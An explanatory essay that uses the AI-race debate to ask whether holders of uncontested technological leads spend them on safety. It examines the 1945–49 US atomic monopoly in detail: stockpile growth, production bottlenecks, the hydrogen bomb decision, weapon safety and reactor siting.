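# What holders of past technology monopolies did with their uncontested lead

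## What is an uncontested technological lead, and what can its holder do with it?

An uncontested technological lead is a period in which one actor, such as a state, company or agency, has a capability that no rival can match. The United States had such a lead from the summer of 1945, when it tested and used the first atomic bombs, until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Such leads are uncommon, but they matter to people who worry about dangerous technologies, many of whom blame competition for carelessness. If they are right, a developer with no close competitor should be more careful, and a handful of past cases can be used to test this.

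### The argument and what it takes for granted

The reasoning is that safety work takes time and money, so a developer that does it moves more slowly, and a rival that skips it may finish first. Each developer therefore cuts corners on safety for fear of the others. A developer without rivals has no such fear, so it takes the time that safety needs.

The current form of the argument comes from the debate about artificial intelligence. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave it an early formal statement in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013): when all the teams in a race know one another's capabilities, the winner takes more precautions the further it is ahead of the runner-up. They thought the same model would fit other technology races with a large prize for finishing first, which gives some support for testing the idea on bombs and telephones. More recent work focuses on the danger of rivalry.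 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may be the first to build an AI far beyond human ability. In an illustrative model from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

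Some behavioural evidence also supports the claim that rivalry increases risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged in a simple race game leaned more towards the unsafe option, and that participants responded to their opponent's earlier moves. This gives much less support to the claim that a developer without rivals will be careful, because such a developer may still lack a motive to take care.

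That further claim already matters in practice. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses the phrase "burning a lead" for a developer that is far enough ahead to slow down alone and spend the time on safety without falling behind. The AI company Anthropic has a policy based on the same idea. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under the policy in place since February 2026, the company will go beyond its baseline safeguards only if other developers do so or if it has a clear lead.

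For any of this to work, the leader must know that it is ahead. A developer relaxes because of the lead it believes it has, which may be larger or smaller than its real lead. Davidson and Hadshar, in an essay on whether to merge the Western AI projects into one, list this knowledge among their conditions, along with fully rational actors, and suggest that failures of either condition may only add noise. That would be true if leaders overrated their rivals about as often as they underrated them. There is reason to doubt this, at least for governments, because a defence ministry risks a war by underrating an enemy but mostly wastes money by overrating one. The leader also needs some idea of how long its lead will last. As Carlsmith points out, it can use up only as much time as its lead provides, and a government that expects a rival in four years will plan differently from one that expects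 a rival in twenty.

The leader must also want safety. Armstrong and colleagues assume this in their model by giving every team a payoff of zero from a disaster, so no team is indifferent to one. Some real developers may not believe in the danger at all, and Carlsmith allows that such an actor could rush ahead whatever anyone else did. Others may see the danger but expect most of the harm to fall on somebody else, so a longer lead changes little for them.

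Finally, the holder can use its lead for safety only if nothing else takes up the time. Organisations have many goals besides safety, and a comfortable lead lets them pursue all of them. Their funders may also decide that a project with no rival needs less money. Davidson and Hadshar describe a version of the problem specific to projects created to win a race. If a government merges its AI developers to beat China, it may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead. People in AI safety have worried about this since at least July 2017, the date of a list titled *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*.

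A leader that meets all these conditions must also be able to do something useful with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the AI models of the day were too weak to show the faults that mattered. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because so much can be learned from current models. The holder of an atomic bomb in 1945 was in the better of these two positions, because it already had the dangerous object and could study it.

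A more direct objection is that rivals can make a developer safer. Davidson and Hadshar observe that competitors scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference. A leader without rivals loses these pressures along with the harmful ones. It may still face racing, because teams inside a single project can race each other. Davidson and Hadshar leave open the empirical question of whether having no rivals makes a developer safer overall.

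The points above do not undermine one argument for having few developers. A reader who replied to their essay compared each new AI project to a draw from an urn that holds some disastrous balls, so fewer projects mean fewer chances of disaster. That may be right, but it does not depend on how a leader uses its time, so the history of past leaders cannot confirm or refute it.

### Leads, monopolies and imagined rivals

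Whether a lead is uncontested depends on what rivals can do, not on whether the leader knows how long its advantage will last. The lead does not have to be overwhelming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough for complete world domination. The United States had an uncontested lead in atomic weapons in 1946, but it did not have a decisive strategic advantage, because its stock of bombs was small and the Soviet Union had a large army in Europe.

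A legal monopoly is a privilege that the state grants or protects, such as a patent or an exclusive franchise. Competitors may be able to make the product and stay out only because a court would stop them. In a market monopoly, one firm serves nearly all the customers, perhaps because it is better or because it owns the wires that everyone else would need. Either kind of monopoly can exist without a technological lead. A secret agency that makes a discovery and never sells it can have a lead without having either monopoly.

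A perceived race is the leader's belief that a rival is close. This belief can drive the leader's choices even when it is false. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared Germany would build one first. Late in 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American work continued at full speed. The true distance between the two programmes explains very little of what the Americans did before that discovery.

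A lead can also grow. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears that AI could give the leader a "runaway advantage", because each generation of systems can help build the next. If so, the time available for safety depends partly on how the leader uses the early part of its lead.

### Four uses of a lead

Safety work is effort to prevent accidents and unintended harm from the technology. For nuclear weapons, it includes designing each weapon to be one-point safe, which means it gives practically no nuclear yield if its conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a fire or a plane crash.

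Control covers the rules and institutions that determine who may hold or use the technology, at home or internationally. Examples include a law that puts weapons under civilian custody and a treaty that provides for inspectors.

Buildup means trying to get more of the technology, or a more powerful version of it. Lead protection means trying to keep others from catching up, through secrecy, exclusion, patents or law. In current AI politics, the two often appear together. Amodei urges democracies to protect their lead by refusing to sell advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. He also urges buildup, in which democracies would seek predominance in powerful AI so that they can outclass autocracies militarily.

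These uses compete for the same slack, meaning the money, staff or time an organisation has beyond what it needs to survive. The holder may also use its slack for none of them and instead pay dividends, cut the budget or work less hard.

Real conduct is hard to sort under these headings because one act can serve two purposes. Suppose an AI company tightens security around its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained system. Davidson and Hadshar note that stronger security makes it harder for dangerous groups to get the technology, which is control, and also preserves the American lead over China, which is lead protection. The company can truthfully give the first reason while acting mainly on the second. Its conduct can reveal which purpose matters more when the two call for different actions. For example, a company that cared only about misuse could teach its rivals how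 to guard their own weights, which a company that cared mostly about staying ahead would not do.

### The cases

The American atomic monopoly comes closest to the definition. The United States exploded the first atomic device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and no other state had a bomb until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. American officials knew that the Soviets would eventually build a bomb but disagreed about when.

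American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) ran most US telephone service for much of the twentieth century through the Bell System, a group of companies that included its laboratory, Bell Labs, and its manufacturer, Western Electric. The Bell System lasted until 1 January 1984, when AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle a federal antitrust suit. It is only a partial example of an uncontested technological lead. It had real technical leads, among them the transistor, which Bell Labs invented in 1947, but its control of the network came from law and from owning the wires, and other companies could make much of the equipment that it kept off the network. Telephones are also far less dangerous than bombs, so the case is more useful for studying how holders protect a lead than for studying safety.

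NASA landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969 and five more times by December 1972. The Soviet Union never landed anyone there, and its Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights. Of all the cases, this one fits least well, because NASA had won a race but held no monopoly in the ordinary sense. Soviet crews kept flying and soon had space stations to fly to. NASA gave up its lead when it stopped flying its Moon rocket in 1973, rather than losing it to a rival. The case is useful because NASA kept doing dangerous work after the race that had justified the hurry was over.

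Intelligence agencies have held leads that almost nobody knew about. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. By the mid-1970s its American counterpart, the National Security Agency, knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method for attacking ciphers. These leads ended when academic researchers independently made the same discoveries and published them, after a few years in the British case and about fifteen in the American one. Both cases fit the idea of an uncontested lead well in terms of capability, but neither agency could know for certain that it was alone, because rival agencies also keep their discoveries secret.

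### Evidence of how a holder spent its lead

Budgets are the natural place to start, but they tend to understate safety work. Few organisations budget for safety separately, and an engineer who redesigns a valve to make it safer may be counted under production. Staffing records help to fill the gap, especially if they show rank as well as numbers, because ten inspectors who can stop a launch may matter more than a hundred who can only write memos. Design requirements are better evidence, since a rule that a weapon must survive a given kind of accident commits the builder to an expense and usually has a date. The dates on which safety measures reached equipment in service also matter, because a requirement can go unimplemented for years.

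Internal documents are the only source for the leader's motives and for what it believed about its rivals. They require careful reading, because officials write to persuade their superiors and agencies choose what to release. Public statements require even more care. For example, Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. That may well be true, but to confirm it, an outsider would need the budgets, the dates and the papers in which the company weighed the choice.

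If the argument is right, a leader should put more of its effort into safety once its rival falls away, and less when a rival returns. Even a complete record of the years of the lead would not settle much by itself, because it would not show these changes. Suppose that a laboratory assigned one in twenty of its staff to safety while it had no rival. The argument looks strong if the figure was one in a hundred during the preceding race, but wrong if it was one in ten. A leader that was careless throughout may have been careless for reasons unrelated to competition.

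NASA's accidents after the Moon landings are not enough evidence that its lead made it less safe. A fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in January 1967, at the height of the race with the Soviet Union.

This comparison can mislead. Engineers learn from accidents, so most technologies grow safer with age whoever is ahead, and a later period will tend to look better than an earlier one. Other events also coincided with the start or end of some monopolies. The American atomic monopoly began just as the Second World War ended and the government was cutting military spending of every kind, so the share spent on safety is a better guide than the amount. The Korean War broke out ten months after the Soviet test, and it is hard to say how much of what followed was a response to the new rival and how much to the war. For the Bell System, the nearest periods of open competition are many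 decades apart, one after Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents expired in the 1890s and the other around the breakup of 1984. The cryptographic agencies are the hardest to judge because they have released too little about any period to provide a firm baseline.

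## How quickly did the United States build atomic bombs while it alone had them?

The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 170 in mid-1949, weeks before the Soviet Union tested its first. Roughly three quarters of the increase came after mid-1948. Buildup is the easiest of the four uses of a lead to measure, and a leading country that felt safe should have had little reason to hurry it.

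### Counting the bombs

The government kept the size of its stockpile secret for decades. Hewlett and Duncan (1972), in *Atomic Shield*, wrote the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme from the Army in January 1947. They had full access to the Commission's files, but secrecy rules forced them to leave out the figures. Outsiders had to guess, and *History of the nuclear stockpile* (Norris, Cochran and Arkin, 1985) put the total at seven hundred by 1950, more than twice the figure the government later released. The Department of Energy first made the official totals for 1949 to 1961 public in *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

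A second, higher series gives 6, 11, 32, 110, 235 and 369 for the years 1945 to 1950. It appears in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives the same figures. The series appears to be derived from the official counts, rather than an early estimate that they corrected, because each figure is the midpoint between two successive official counts, rounded up where necessary. For example, 11 is halfway between 9 and 13, and 369 is the rounded midpoint between 299 and the 1951 count of 438. The pattern holds for every year up to 1960.

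| Year | Official count | Built | Retired | Total explosive power (kilotons of TNT) | NRDC figure, end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 6 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 3 | 4,190 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 135 | 9,530 | 369 |

The two series almost certainly differ because they count bombs at different times of year. The NRDC gives figures for the end of each year, whereas Norris and colleagues date the count of 13 to the end of June 1947. The official counts from 1946 onwards are therefore probably for 30 June, then the end of the government's financial year, and the higher series seems to estimate each December figure as the midpoint between the official counts before and after it. The official count of two bombs for 1945 must be for later in the year, because the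 first test took place in July. If this is right, all 170 bombs counted for 1949 were built before the Soviet test, and the last column is not independent evidence.

The bombs in these counts were not necessarily ready to drop. The stockpile of mid-1947 consisted of bombs of the type used on Nagasaki, which came in separate parts. The assembly was the casing, the electrical gear and a hollow sphere of high explosive. The core was a ball of plutonium, which the explosive squeezed until it could sustain a chain reaction. Inside the core, an initiator released neutrons to start the reaction at the right instant. Initiators contained polonium, which loses half its strength in about 138 days, so the United States had to keep making new ones. The number of bombs the country could use depended on whichever part was scarcest.

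In early 1947 this difference was large. On 3 April David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, brought President Truman a report so sensitive that it left the number of complete sets of bomb parts blank. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Lilienthal said the number aloud, and it badly shook Truman. The number was probably about seven, and nobody had assembled any of the sets. The civilian teams that used to assemble bombs had broken up, and the military had not finished training their replacements.

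### The Air Force request of September 1945

The military had wanted far more bombs than this from the start. On 15 September 1945, less than two weeks after Japan's formal surrender, Major General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces sent an estimate of bomb requirements to General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project. The planners took only the Soviet Union seriously as an enemy, and they aimed to destroy its ability to wage war in a single opening blow.

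The planners drew up a minimum plan covering 15 Soviet cities, chosen mainly for their industry, and an ideal plan covering 66. At roughly three bombs a city, the plans required 39 and 204 bombs. To each plan they added ten bombs for bases that the enemy might seize in the Western Hemisphere and ten to block routes such as the Suez and Kiel canals, which raised the totals to 59 and 224. They assumed that only 48 per cent of the bombs would be effective, because some bombers would crash, miss or be shot down. Dividing by 0.48 gave a minimum of 123 bombs and an ideal of 466.

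Groves, who had material for one or two bombs at the time, called the number excessive. He thought the Air Forces had underrated the bomb, because one would usually be enough to destroy a city. He did not object to the plan itself, and fear of a Soviet atomic attack cannot explain why, since he believed the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build its own bomb. The stockpile passed Norstad's minimum in the year before the Soviet test and his ideal figure some time after the middle of 1951.

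### Why there were so few before 1948

The shortfall came from shortages of people, parts and raw material. Most of the leading scientists went home after the war. They had made the first bombs largely by trial and error, and according to Hewlett and Duncan they left behind thousands of technical reports but no production lines or operating manuals. Their successors did not know whether a new explosive charge would behave like one made in 1945, or whether the wartime charges had been reliable or had worked by luck. Families at Los Alamos lived in plywood huts and trailers on unpaved streets, which made recruitment harder. The laboratory's engineering branch at Sandia, near Albuquerque, spent much of 1946 on the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll and did not focus on stockpile work until 1947.

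Two parts held up production the most: the shaped explosive blocks, or castings, that directed the blast inwards, and the initiator. A Navy station in the Californian desert had taken over making the castings and spent months producing unusable ones. Acceptable castings arrived in April 1947. The chemical company Monsanto made the initiators in temporary quarters in Dayton, Ohio, while it waited for a new underground plant. Los Alamos had to make up the shortfall, which took resources away from its research.

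The supply of core material was just as fragile. Plutonium came from three reactors at Hanford in Washington State, where the graphite was swelling and bending the tubes that held the fuel. The process that extracted the plutonium left the remaining uranium in waste tanks, even though the country depended on one mine in the Belgian Congo and a small one in Canada for its ore. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, ran smoothly and produced plenty of uranium-235, the other material that can power a bomb. But only the Hiroshima design had used it, and that design was very wasteful.

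The stockpile was small even though the United States put weapons ahead of civilian nuclear power. In late March 1947 the Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, reviewed its entire programme and ranked reviving weapons work at Los Alamos first, a chemical process to recover wasted uranium second, and new reactors at Hanford third. The Commission acted at once. With engineers scarce and almost no usable bombs, it told General Electric, which ran Hanford, to put its main effort into the uranium process and the reactors, and to cut a planned nuclear power laboratory from 36 million dollars to 20 million.

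For about the first year and a half after the war, the government let the bomb programme run down along with the rest of the armed forces, though not deliberately. Hewlett and Duncan suggest that the monopoly served as an excuse for small defence budgets. In effect, the country therefore used some of its lead to demobilise and spend less.

### What sped production up

The American stockpile grew from 13 bombs to 50 between mid-1947 and mid-1948. The best-known causes of the later buildup came too late to explain much of this growth. The Sandstone tests took place in April and May 1948, and the Soviet blockade of West Berlin began in the last week of June. The growth owed more to the repairs of 1947: new castings, more initiators, trained assembly teams, and Hanford reactors that kept running longer than expected.

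Cores made of both plutonium and uranium-235 also helped. The Commission had begun to stockpile these composite cores by the end of 1947. They let it use Oak Ridge's plentiful uranium in the more efficient type of bomb and made it less dependent on Hanford.

Sandstone tested the larger improvement. Truman approved the series in June 1947, and a military task force of almost ten thousand men went to Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll from which the planners intended to remove about 140 islanders. The three explosions tested composite cores and a new arrangement called levitation. In the Nagasaki bomb, the explosive pressed directly on heavy layers packed tightly around the core. A levitated core hangs inside a gap, so the material around it can pick up speed before it strikes, much as a swung hammer drives a nail better than one pressed against it. Norris and colleagues report that levitation raised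 the yield from the same quantity of nuclear material by 75 per cent. The Commission could use the gain to make more powerful bombs or more of them, and the tests made it possible to double the small stockpile.

The new cores went into the Mark 4, the first atomic bomb built for mass production. Its predecessor, the Mark 3, was an improved version of the Nagasaki bomb, but it was a poor operational weapon because it was too big and heavy, badly shaped, weak in the tail and slow to assemble. Production of the Mark 4 ran from March 1949 to April 1951. The official count for 1950 lists 264 bombs added to the stockpile and 135 retired, which probably reflects Mark 4s replacing older models. The Department of Energy includes conversions and modifications among its retirements, so some of the retired bombs may have returned to the stockpile in a new form.

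The Berlin crisis affected plans for later years more than it affected the number of bombs on hand. After the crisis, the Commission decided to add a third modern uranium plant at Oak Ridge. In May 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, concluded that they needed far more bombs than all these plants could supply. Meeting their demand would take a fourth uranium plant and the redesign of one of the new Hanford reactors. The Joint Chiefs reached this conclusion three months before the Soviet test, but Truman approved the expansion only in October, after learning of the test.

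### How long officials expected to be alone

American forecasts of how long the monopoly would last varied widely. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science for the government, warned that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. Groves estimated twenty years. By January 1948 a presidential commission on air power under Thomas Finletter was planning for the possibility that the Soviet Union could launch a full-scale air attack, presumably with atomic bombs, by January 1953. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely.

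The first Soviet explosion came on 29 August 1949, almost exactly four years after the war and close to when Bush and Conant had predicted. Most later forecasters had overestimated the American lead. Defence ministries have good reasons to underestimate their lead instead, and overestimating it should have made the Americans calmer than the facts warranted. Yet the Joint Chiefs made their demand in May, when officials still thought the monopoly could last several more years.

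The government had also been slow to arrange for the detection of foreign atomic tests, and in the spring of 1947 no American agency was responsible for it. Hewlett and Duncan credit Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, with pressing the issue until the Air Force took on the job that September. Experts had warned that an effective network would need at least two years, and it was ready just in time. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test over the North Pacific on 3 September 1949. But the CIA was still circulating its forecast of mid-1950 to mid-1953 on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion.

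Truman announced the news on 23 September. It shocked the public and started an argument within the government about whether to respond with a far more powerful weapon.

### Did the monopoly produce the buildup, or did rivalry?

The stockpile figures do not show the clean break that Hewlett and Duncan see in the summer of 1949, after which military demands increasingly pushed aside hopes for peaceful atomic energy. The stockpile grew nineteenfold between mid-1946 and mid-1949, from nine bombs to 170, and fivefold in the next three years, to 841. The United States added 161 bombs in the first period and 671 in the second. Neither comparison means much by itself, because a stockpile of nine is easy to multiply and factories normally make more of a new product the following year.

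The delay between a decision and a bomb matters more. In 1947 the Commission's production chief estimated that a replacement reactor at Hanford would take eighteen months to two years to build, and an entirely new complex at least a year longer. Much of what entered the stockpile in 1949 and 1950 therefore resulted from decisions officials made in 1947 and 1948, when they had no atomic rival and most expected none for years. By the same reasoning, decisions made after the Soviet test mostly affected the stockpile from about 1952 onwards. These included the great expansion after the Korean War began in June 1950, with new plants in South Carolina and Kentucky. The stockpile reached 1,169 in 1953 and 18,638 in 1960.

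The buildup began during the monopoly, which counts against the expectation that a lead makes its holder less eager to build more of a dangerous technology. Norstad made his request within weeks of victory, the Commission put weapons first as soon as it could act, and the Joint Chiefs asked for a further expansion while they still thought they had time.

But the Americans wanted bombs because they feared the Soviet Union, not because they had a monopoly, and the Soviet Union was a military rival long before it had atomic weapons. American planners saw no cheap way to match its army in Europe with soldiers. The blockade of Berlin gave the Commission a reason for another uranium plant even though the Soviets had no bomb yet. A leader can be years ahead in one technology and still feel threatened, and it may then build more of that technology because that is where its advantage lies.

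Competition between the armed services also encouraged the buildup. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) lists it as one of three causes of the arsenal's growth, along with a belief in technical superiority and a very demanding idea of what would deter an attack. The Air Force, which became a separate service in 1947, controlled the only means of delivering atomic bombs, and the other services resented this. In May 1948 Los Alamos began work on the Mark 5, a lighter bomb for "tactical" use, meaning against forces in the field. It is hard to say how much of the growth before 1949 came from this rivalry, since the early bombs were too heavy for most aircraft and too few to share. The rivalry became much more important in the 1950s, when each service acquired its own nuclear weapons.

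The hydrogen bomb is the best evidence that the United States did not hurry during the four years when it alone had atomic bombs. Oppenheimer's group had seen in the summer of 1942 that a fission bomb might set off a much larger explosion by fusing light elements such as hydrogen. The idea had a low priority during the war and only a slightly higher one afterwards. Edward Teller and a few colleagues at Los Alamos studied two versions on paper in 1946, and in April 1947 the Commission's advisers recommended more work on the subject but warned that early success was unlikely.

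After the Soviet test, supporters of the hydrogen bomb in Congress, the military and the laboratories pressed for an all-out effort to build it. The advisory committee met from 28 to 30 October 1949 and opposed such an effort, partly on moral grounds and partly because nobody yet knew how to make the bomb work. Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet explosion. The physics looked no more promising by then, and calculations at Los Alamos that spring made the original design look worse. The only large change was that the Soviet Union now had an atomic bomb. The American lead had given the government time, but the government had not planned to use it for caution. It had put off the hydrogen bomb mainly because the weapon looked difficult and ordinary atomic bombs took priority.

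Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a workable design for a hydrogen bomb in early 1951. The first full test, on 31 October 1952, released 10.4 megatons, more than all the bombs in the American stockpile of 1950 put together.

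## How much was done to make atomic weapons and reactors safe between 1945 and 1949?

The United States did little to engineer its atomic bombs against accidents while it was the only country that had them. It stored the nuclear core apart from the explosive, and a bomb without its core could not produce a nuclear explosion. People who worked with reactors and laboratory experiments could not separate the dangerous parts this way, and did more about safety.

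### How an early bomb could go off by accident

A Nagasaki-type bomb held more than two tons of high explosive, which a crash or fire could set off. The blast alone would kill anyone nearby, and with the core in place there was also some risk of a nuclear explosion. The bomb was designed to set off the explosive at many points at once, squeezing the core evenly. An accident would normally set it off at one point, but even the resulting uneven squeeze can start a chain reaction if the core contains enough material.

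One-point safety guards against such an accident, and the United States later set a numerical standard for it. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) gives the threshold as a one-in-a-million chance that the nuclear yield will exceed the equivalent of four pounds of TNT, which is about a ten-millionth of the yield of the Nagasaki bomb.

The Hiroshima bomb used propellant, not high explosive, to fire one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel, so a fire that set off the propellant could have caused a full nuclear explosion. Captain William Parsons, the Navy officer in charge of the bomb on the flight, had seen bombers crash on take-off from the island of Tinian, and he loaded the propellant only once the aircraft was in the air. The design of the Nagasaki bomb did not allow this precaution, and the aircraft carrying it took off three days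 later with the core already inside the bomb.

### Why the core stayed out of the bomb

After the war, crews put the core into a bomb only when preparing for an attack. Stevens, who worked on weapon safety for three decades, describes the protection as absolute unless someone deliberately inserted the core. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls the practice "the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety", because the weapon did not physically exist until a crew assembled it.

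Safety was probably not the main reason for storing bombs in pieces, because they were hard to store assembled. The initiators decayed within months, and even the batteries of the improved Mark 4 held their charge for only three weeks. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a report by Sandia Corporation, which ran the Sandia laboratory, relates the practice to the military plans of the late 1940s. Planners expected enough warning of a war to put the bombs together, and they had so few that they cared most about each one working over its target. Separate storage suited these plans, so officials did not yet have to choose between safety and readiness.

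Putting the core in after take-off was more clearly a safety measure. Mark, Hunter and Wechsler (1983), in *Weapon Design*, recall an early concern about handling nuclear weapons, especially during take-off. In August 1950, a B-29 crashed just after leaving what is now Travis Air Force Base in California, and the explosive in its bomb detonated. Nineteen people died, but the bomb had no core in it, so there was no nuclear explosion.

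### What the designers of the Mark 4 wanted most

Nuclear safety was a design goal for the Mark 4, according to Stevens. The crew could store the core at a safe distance from the explosive until after take-off, then insert it in the bomb bay, which took about 30 minutes.

*Final Evaluation Report MK IV MOD 0 FM Bomb* (Hoffman, Ayers and colleagues, 1949) lists three primary objectives, none of which is safety: quicker and more flexible assembly in the field, a more reliable and rugged bomb, and a better flight path. The introduction covers safety under the same heading as ruggedness and reliability. It argues that a simpler design helps all three, but most of the improvements it then describes are to reliability and resistance to damage.

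Hoffman and colleagues mention in-flight insertion when they estimate how long the bomb takes to prepare. A crew could check a Mark 4 on the ground in under two hours if it had fitted the detonators at a rear base and left the core to be inserted in flight. The same work on a Mark 3 took a larger team at least eight hours. The outer case was also designed to make the core easy to insert, to save time and skilled labour. The same feature could serve both safety and speed, so Stevens may be right about the designers' intentions, but the evaluation suggests that speed mattered more to them.

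The report is dated 13 September 1949, ten days before Truman announced the Soviet test, so it is good evidence of priorities under the monopoly. Its account of ground handling also shows how little was known about accidents. No Mark 4 containing real high explosive had yet been dropped. The report's one example of rough treatment was a bomb with dummy charges whose trailer broke down while being towed. The bomb suffered a damaged fin and some scratches, and its electrical system still worked.

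Keeping the core separate also gave no protection once the crew had inserted it. Later calculations at Los Alamos showed that some complete weapons of this kind were not one-point safe. If their high explosive detonated at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield was considerably higher than the modern standard allows, so a crash on the way to the target might have caused a nuclear explosion.

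The weapons laboratories gave much more exact attention to reliability than to safety. Los Alamos aimed for fewer than one bomb in 50,000 to fall short of its full yield, because nuclear material was too scarce to waste. Stevens quotes no numerical limits on accidental nuclear explosions for weapons earlier than the mid-1950s. Sandia began building a specialist reliability group in 1951 but did not set up an equivalent group for safe weapon design until 1968.

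Officials continued to treat safety as someone else's problem, or as a wartime one, after the monopoly ended. By 1952 the Commission and the Defense Department were arguing over who should design which parts of a weapon. They settled the matter in two basic documents of 21 and 22 January 1953, neither of which addressed safety. Stevens explains that officials thought of safety as a wartime concern because nobody was supposed to install the core in peacetime. By January 1953 the Soviet Union had had the bomb for more than three years, so the lack of a rival cannot explain the omission.

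### Laboratory deaths and the siting of reactors

Scientists at Los Alamos handled complete cores. To measure how close each core was to a self-sustaining chain reaction, they surrounded it with material that reflected neutrons back into it. If they went slightly too far, they caused a criticality accident, in which the chain reaction released a burst of radiation that could kill but produced no great explosion.

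On 21 August 1945, a week after Japan's surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks around a plutonium core by hand when he dropped one onto it. He died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a beryllium shell slightly open around the same core. The screwdriver slipped, the shell closed, and Slotin died nine days later. Los Alamos then banned doing such experiments by hand, and operators ran them with machines controlled from about a quarter of a mile away.

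The laboratory's staff still did this work by hand nine months after Daghlian's accident, and stopped only after another death. During those months the country was at peace and no rival was close to a bomb, so the hurry of the war cannot excuse the second accident.

Reactors had a better record of foresight. In 1947, its first year, the Commission set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller to review the dangers of its reactors. No reactor had yet had a serious accident, but the committee assumed that one might release its radioactive contents into the air. Its main remedy was distance. By 1950 it had settled on a formula for the radius of the area around a reactor in which nobody should live:

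R = 0.01 × √P

Here R is the distance in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The original reactors at Hanford had a design output of 250,000 kilowatts. The square root of 250,000 is 500, so each needed an empty area five miles in radius. Quadrupling the output would only double the distance, to ten miles. The square root makes sense because a reactor's radioactive contents grow roughly in proportion to its power. If the dose a person receives falls with the square of the distance, the distance must grow with the square root of the power to keep the dose at the boundary the same.

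The committee's objection to a powerful test reactor near Chicago influenced the Commission's 1949 decision to put that reactor and others in a remote part of Idaho. The committee's rule for how much empty land should surround a reactor became impractical as reactors grew, since a modern power station producing three million kilowatts of heat would need about 17 miles on every side. Engineers later relied more on strong, airtight buildings to contain a release.

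This is the best example of the Americans working on safety during the monopoly without waiting for a disaster, but the idea of using distance to protect people came from the war. When the Army chose Hanford for its reactors in early 1943, at the height of its imagined race with Germany, its criteria ruled out any town of more than a thousand people within 20 miles of the dangerous area. The end of the war probably did more for safety in the plant that extracted plutonium. Hanford's managers began to let used fuel cool for longer before dissolving it, which gave radioactive iodine more time to decay and reduced the amount released through the stack.

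### What changed when the core moved inside the bomb

In the mid-1950s Los Alamos developed weapons with the core permanently sealed inside the explosive. These weapons used nuclear material more efficiently, needed less maintenance, and were ready for immediate use. Readiness mattered more as Soviet bombers and missiles shortened the warning the United States would have of an attack. From the late 1950s, bombers stood on runways or flew patrols with complete weapons aboard.

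Safety now depended on the weapon itself. It had to be one-point safe, and its electrical system had to keep power from reaching the detonators in a crash, a fire or a careless test. Most American work on weapon safety came after this change. Stevens is the source for most of the dates.

| Date | Measure | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1955 | The Commission begins tests in Nevada to find out whether new designs are one-point safe | The coming of sealed cores |
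| March 1957 | A military board reviews 14 sealed-core projects and makes 18 recommendations | The Secretary of the Air Force, a former head of Sandia, worries about a new air-defence weapon |
| 1958 | The armed services begin formal reporting of nuclear weapon accidents | More weapons in more places, and poor records of past accidents |
| August 1959 | Sandia supplies switches that block a missile warhead's arming circuit until they sense a launch | Air Force reviewers warn that one knowledgeable person could detonate the warhead |
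| June 1960 | The Defense Department requires safety studies of every nuclear weapon system | The Air Force has been doing such studies since 1957 |
| June 1962 | President Kennedy orders coded locks for American weapons assigned to NATO | Members of Congress visit Europe and criticise the custody of weapons there |
| March 1968 | The Walske letter sets numerical limits on accidental nuclear explosions | Agencies have been calculating the risk in different ways |
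| 1977 | The first bomb with redesigned safety hardware, a version of the B61, enters the stockpile | Accidents in the 1960s and Sandia's tests of burnt components |

The locks mainly guarded against unauthorised use, which is more a matter of control than of safety. Sandia kept the locks and safety switches separate inside the weapon because a lock had to be released soon after an order arrived, while a safety switch had to block the current until as late as possible.

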